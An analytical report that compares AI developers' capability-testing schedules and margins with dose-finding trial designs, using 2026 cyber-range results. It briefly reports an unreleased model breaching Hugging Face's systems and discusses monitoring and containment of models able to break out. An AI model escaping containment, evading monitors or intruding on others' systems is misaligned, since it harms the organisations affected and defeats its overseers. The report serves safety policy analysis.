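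Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 74 to 100 percent for the true success rate. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is still far too large to attribute to chance, but the institute notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different instructions.

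Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in full the test conditions, which limit what we can conclude about real networks. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, roughly that of an attacker already inside the network but without login details. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search.

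The test was also demanding because Zero Energy, unlike earlier ranges, had no weak route planted by the institute for models to find. Both models had to work out their own approach, and they did original security research instead of only applying known methods. The institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what they can do.

A change from no successes to nothing but successes need not mean a sudden leap in ability, as the ten-step example shows. An earlier and easier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If those steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 91 to 99 percent would raise the pass rate from 5 to 72 percent. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. Under the same assumptions, these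 pass rates correspond to success rates of about 96.3 and 98.4 percent per step. With only ten attempts each, chance alone could easily have produced the difference.

Results on shorter tasks fit this explanation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, compared the same two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on individual challenges. The average success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting software flaws. In evading detection it hardly changed, from 51 to 52 percent. The older model's scores in the first two categories were already high, so they were little help in predicting that its successor would always solve Zero Energy, which the older model never solved. The two organisations used different tasks, however, so we can't calculate one result from the other.

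Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the institute considers its own results evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which involves attacks on hardened targets. Both findings can be correct because the targets and conditions differed. However, a developer who had seen only one might have decided differently about safeguards.

We also cannot use these results to estimate how much compute it takes to reach this level. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the three models, and they may also differ in their data, reinforcement learning and use of tools. Their release order does not measure compute, so a curve fitted to the three results could not predict the result of a fourth model.

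The institute's own expectations were too low. It spent five months building Zero Energy and expected the range to stay difficult for much longer, and it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. OpenAI got a more useful warning from testing GPT-6 Astra directly. Before releasing the model, the company said preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower.

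## Compute steps compared with dose steps, 2023 to 2026

A developer that can't rely on forecasts has to limit how much a model can improve between tests, much as investigators limit how far they raise a dose before looking at the results.

### How far apart developers have placed their tests

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment on handling catastrophic risks from its models. The company promised to test them for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the training compute a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods, so a better method counts as extra compute.

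A model can pass a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning below the level of ability it was worried about, aiming for a margin of about six times the compute. If a model is just short of the warning level at one test and has been trained with four times as much compute by the next, its compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches the threshold. Training can therefore continue while testers work. At a constant rate of computing, the total compute of a run that has lasted two months grows by a factor of 1.5 in the third.

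OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a smaller step three months later. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The companies' later policies were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

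| Policy | Compute step between tests | Timing | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | At least every 3 months | About 6 times the compute |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | As often as needed, with monthly reports | No figure |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | After 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | No figure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Before each major deployment | No figure |
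| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | A risk report every 3 to 6 months | No figure |

Anthropic wrote in the policy's change log that testing every three months had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods. It also wrote that it dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic could still shorten the step when a model came out just below a threshold, by limiting further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

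OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests before deployment, and adds a checkpoint during development only if the company's forecasts and threat models justify one. OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before. When this happens, training compute is a poorer measure of how much two models differ in ability.

A time limit avoids that problem but allows larger steps when progress speeds up. Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. Over the three to six months between risk reports, effective compute would grow 1.7 to 3 times at the normal pace and 3 to 9 times at the doubled pace. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly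 greater risks, but this helps only if the company notices the change in time.

The consequences of reaching a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says it can't promise to act alone in following its recommendations for the industry, because developers with weaker protections might then determine the pace of AI development.

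OpenAI was revising its safety framework in autumn 2026, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In August the company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at smaller scales. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that a framework for this was still in progress.

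The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not set a common interval either. Developers that sign it choose their own trigger points for lighter tests, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development.

### How much of this rests on a fitted curve

The CRM uses the fitted curve to choose the next dose, but none of these schedules uses a scaling law to choose the next compute step. Their twofold and fourfold steps follow fixed rules, as in the 3+3 design, and the test results mainly determine whether training can continue.

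However, developers need a scaling law to measure the step. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking effective compute through a model's loss on a test set. Suppose the loss has fallen by 0.20 for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new training method lowers it by 0.12 with no extra compute. The method then counts as a fourfold increase in compute (10^0.6), and a test is due. If the true figure were 0.30 per tenfold increase, the same improvement would count as only a 2.5-fold increase, and no test would be due. A wrong scaling law would therefore change the timing of the test but not its result.

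A dangerous ability can also grow quickly while the loss falls smoothly. In 2024 Anthropic planned to track effective compute on material more closely related to its thresholds, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. This should help, but an average over several subjects can still hide a sudden change in one skill.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a forecast before each training run but described these forecasts as "not hard commitments", and its 2024 policy called only for informal estimates. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave forecasts more weight. In one of its examples, researchers discover a better prompting technique, and updated scaling estimates then put a model on course to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months. That forecast alone is enough to stop further development until safeguards are in place.

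In an amended S-1 filed on November 10, 2026, a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under its 2026 policy, the threshold is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. Anthropic cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than … what we have observed from current models". The policy gives no formula for such an expectation, so the statement need not rest on a scaling fit.

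Acting when the threshold is expected to be crossed is cautious, like withholding a dose that the model predicts to be too toxic. Under the July version of the policy, meeting this threshold requires an outside review of any risk report that Anthropic has significantly redacted, but it does not automatically halt training. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

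Anthropic modelled its original safety levels loosely on those for handling dangerous pathogens. The comparison below with dose-finding trials is this report's own.

### What a trial has and AI scaling lacks

A dose-finding trial has a fixed list of doses, and every patient at level 3 gets the same drug in the same amount. A developer can also fix a list of compute levels, but the same amount of compute produces a different model if the data or training methods change. Even a finished model can do more with better tools or more time to reason. Applying a curve fitted to last year's models to newer ones may therefore be like using one drug's dose-toxicity curve for another drug. The checkpoints of a single training run with unchanged methods come closest to a fixed list of doses.

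Trials also produce repeated, independent outcomes at the same dose, and the convergence proofs rely on this. A developer usually trains its largest model only once, and testing that model a thousand times is like taking a thousand measurements of one patient. The tests can show what that model can do, which is enough for a decision about it, but they can't show how much another model trained at the same scale would differ.

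The attempts aren't fully independent either, since a model may always solve some tasks and never solve others. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over 50 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5. These attempts measure the model's average ability on such tasks only about as precisely as 95 independent attempts would.

Losing observations from above the target is more serious. Under the funnelling condition, results from doses that are too toxic bring the trial back down. A developer that must never cross a threshold gets results only from below it, so nothing corrects an estimate that makes the next step look too safe. The impossibility theorem concerns the same difficulty. A trial can get around it by occasionally giving a neighbouring dose, but a developer can't do this if the neighbouring scale may be over the threshold.

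A trial can return to a lower dose after a DLT. This helps later patients but doesn't undo the harm to the first. A developer can also go back to a smaller model. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model passed the next level during training, staff had to lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. Going back works only if nobody has stolen the weights and the model has not already caused harm. Keeping a model unreleased does not guarantee this. According to Axios, the OpenAI model that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was unreleased.

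A dose-escalation trial sets a target rate of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) and learns from those that occur. Anthropic's 2023 policy concerned events that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no developer could set a similar target for those. Testers also cannot show that the risk is zero. If a model fails all of 1,000 independent attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate is still about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a million attempts by attackers would produce about 3,000 successes.

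Developers therefore set limits on test scores. Anthropic's first policy, for example, used a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks as an early sign that a model could copy itself and operate without human help. Such a rate is easy to measure, but it is only evidence about a possible harm, whereas a dose-limiting toxicity is the harm that the trial is designed to limit.

The fixed list and repeated outcomes for a single model are therefore still partly available. If crossing the threshold even once could be catastrophic, a developer has neither results from both sides of the target nor a tolerable rate of harm. The developer can go back only if the model stays contained. Without these conditions, the convergence theorems do not apply to a developer approaching such a threshold.

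### What a developer can do that a trial cannot

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Testers can let a model attack a simulated company without harming a real one, while a trial cannot test a dangerous dose without exposing a patient to its effects. Testers can also repeat the test thousands of times, resetting the network after each attempt and changing one condition at a time. No trial could treat 500 patients at each dose, but 500 attempts would cost roughly $84,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

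Whether a developer can use this advantage on both sides of a threshold depends on what the threshold restricts. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before release, but with suitable security OpenAI can deliberately train a model past this level, measure it and keep it private. This provides the observations above the target that a dose-finding design needs. The "Critical" level calls for safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

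Testing is harmless only while containment works, and containment becomes harder as models get better at breaking out. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored. If its monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

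Another advantage is that AI developers can experiment with small training runs. A run with a hundredth of the compute costs about a hundredth as much, so a developer can repeat it several times to learn how much models vary at that scale. Small runs can also show whether a new training method changes the slope of the scaling curve, but they provide little information about a sharp break in the curve at a larger scale.

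### A fourfold step on two curves

Suppose a model passes a test for a dangerous capability 5 percent of the time. Its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a pass rate p, are now −2.94 and have so far risen by 1.5 with every tenfold increase in compute. A fourfold increase is 0.602 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so if the slope stays the same, it adds 0.90 to the log-odds and raises the pass rate to about 11 percent. If the slope triples at the current scale, the same increase adds 2.71 and raises the pass rate to about 44 percent. A tenfold increase raises it to about 19 percent with the original slope and 83 percent with the tripled slope.

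The two curves differ only beyond the current scale, so they fit all past results equally well, and more runs at smaller scales can't distinguish between them. If the developer gives each curve a weight of one half, the averaged forecast for the fourfold step is about 28 percent. As with skeletons that fit equally well, the posterior weights equal the prior weights, so the prior alone determines that figure. The forecast would be 15 percent with 90 percent of the prior weight on the steady curve, and 41 percent with 90 percent on the steeper curve.

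Averaging can also hide the risk of crossing a limit. Suppose the developer wants the pass rate to stay below 20 percent. The average forecast of 15 percent is below that limit, but it includes a one-in-ten chance of a 44 percent pass rate. When a threshold must not be crossed, the developer needs the probability of crossing it, which here is the prior weight of the steeper curve.

### Choosing the step and the margin

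The largest safe step is 10 raised to the power (gap / slope), where the gap is the difference in log-odds between the present pass rate and the limit. The gap between 5 and 20 percent is 1.56, so the developer could increase compute about 10.9-fold with the old slope of 1.5, but only 2.2-fold with the tripled slope of 4.5. Tripling the slope reduces any safe step to its cube root, so a developer who considers a fourfold step safe would take a step of about 1.6-fold to allow for a tripled slope.

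A margin can fail in the same way. At the old slope, a sixfold margin below the 20 percent limit puts the warning level at a pass rate of 7.2 percent. A model just short of that level would reach 16 percent after a fourfold step, so testers would be warned before it reached the limit, as Anthropic intended in 2023. If the slope tripled, the same step would take the model to 54 percent, because it would have the effect of a 64-fold step at the old slope. The margin would then also have to be 64-fold. With fourfold steps, a sixfold margin is enough only if the slope increases by no more than 29 percent.

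A 64-fold margin would put the warning level at a pass rate of 1.6 percent, which today's model, at 5 percent, would already have passed. If the slope then stayed the same, the developer would have stopped far too early.

Smaller steps protect better with the same margin. In the table below, the pass rates start from 5 percent. The table also shows how many attempts testers would need to tell the two slopes apart with a 5 percent chance of error in either direction, if all attempts were independent.

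| Compute step | Pass rate, old slope (%) | Pass rate, tripled slope (%) | Attempts needed to tell the slopes apart | Steepest slope a sixfold margin covers, relative to the old slope | Tests per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 5.7 | 7.5 | 2,100 | 8.0 times | 10.3 |
| 1.5 times | 6.4 | 10.4 | 510 | 4.4 times | 5.7 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 16.9 | 130 | 2.6 times | 3.3 |
| 4 times | 11.5 | 44.1 | 17 | 1.3 times | 1.7 |
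| 10 times | 19.1 | 82.6 | 4 | 0.8 times | 1 |

After a fourfold step, a few tests are enough to show that the slope has tripled, but by then the model is far over the limit. After a 1.5-fold step, the model still passes only about 10 percent of tests, and testers need hundreds of them to see the change. A developer can run that many tests, but a phase I trial can't enroll that many patients. One small step beyond the break can settle which curve is right, which no number of smaller runs could have done. For example, if the developer initially gives the steeper curve a weight of 10 percent and the model passes 52 of 500 tests after a 1.5-fold step, that weight rises to 97 percent.

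This protection is incomplete. The slope could change again right after the test, so the developer has to keep taking small steps. If an ability appears almost all at once, no practical step size keeps the model below the limit. A margin also has to cover any training that continues during the tests. The figures in the table leave no room for that, so a developer who wants to use the whole margin between tests must pause training during each one.

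### The cost of smaller steps

Training a separate model at every step takes a lot of compute if the steps are small. With fourfold steps, the smaller models together use about a third as much compute as the largest. With twofold steps they use as much as the largest, and with 1.5-fold steps they use twice as much.

Testing checkpoints during a single run avoids most of this compute. If testers fine-tune each checkpoint with 1 percent of the compute used to reach it, fine-tuning would take about 1.3 percent of the run's total compute with fourfold steps and 3 percent with 1.5-fold steps.

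But an unfinished model may look weaker than it is. Anthropic warned that such a model would still lack some of its fine-tuning, and that mid-run performance might not rise evenly with compute. In the example, if missing fine-tuning lowered the log-odds by 1, a measured pass rate of 5 percent would correspond to 12.5 percent in the finished model, well above the warning level. Testers therefore have to fine-tune each checkpoint before testing, or set a lower warning level for unfinished models.

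The time that testing takes is probably a bigger drawback than the computing it uses. In 2024 Anthropic hoped to complete each full assessment and the decision that followed within about a month. If training stopped for a month at each test, a tenfold increase in compute would mean waiting about 1.7 months with fourfold steps and 5.7 months with 1.5-fold steps. Testing more often can also make each test less thorough, as Anthropic found with its three-month limit.

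The company's first policy allowed testers to reduce this burden by starting with a quick test, such as multiple-choice questions, and running more demanding tests only if the results showed warning signs. A developer could do this at every small step and keep full assessments for larger steps, provided that the quick test responds to the same changes in ability. A quick test that measures only knowledge may miss an improvement in carrying out long tasks.

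Delays also matter more when competitors don't accept them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards at successive thresholds. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity rises and falls with the loss, so the other tests would have to detect a sudden gain in a particular skill.
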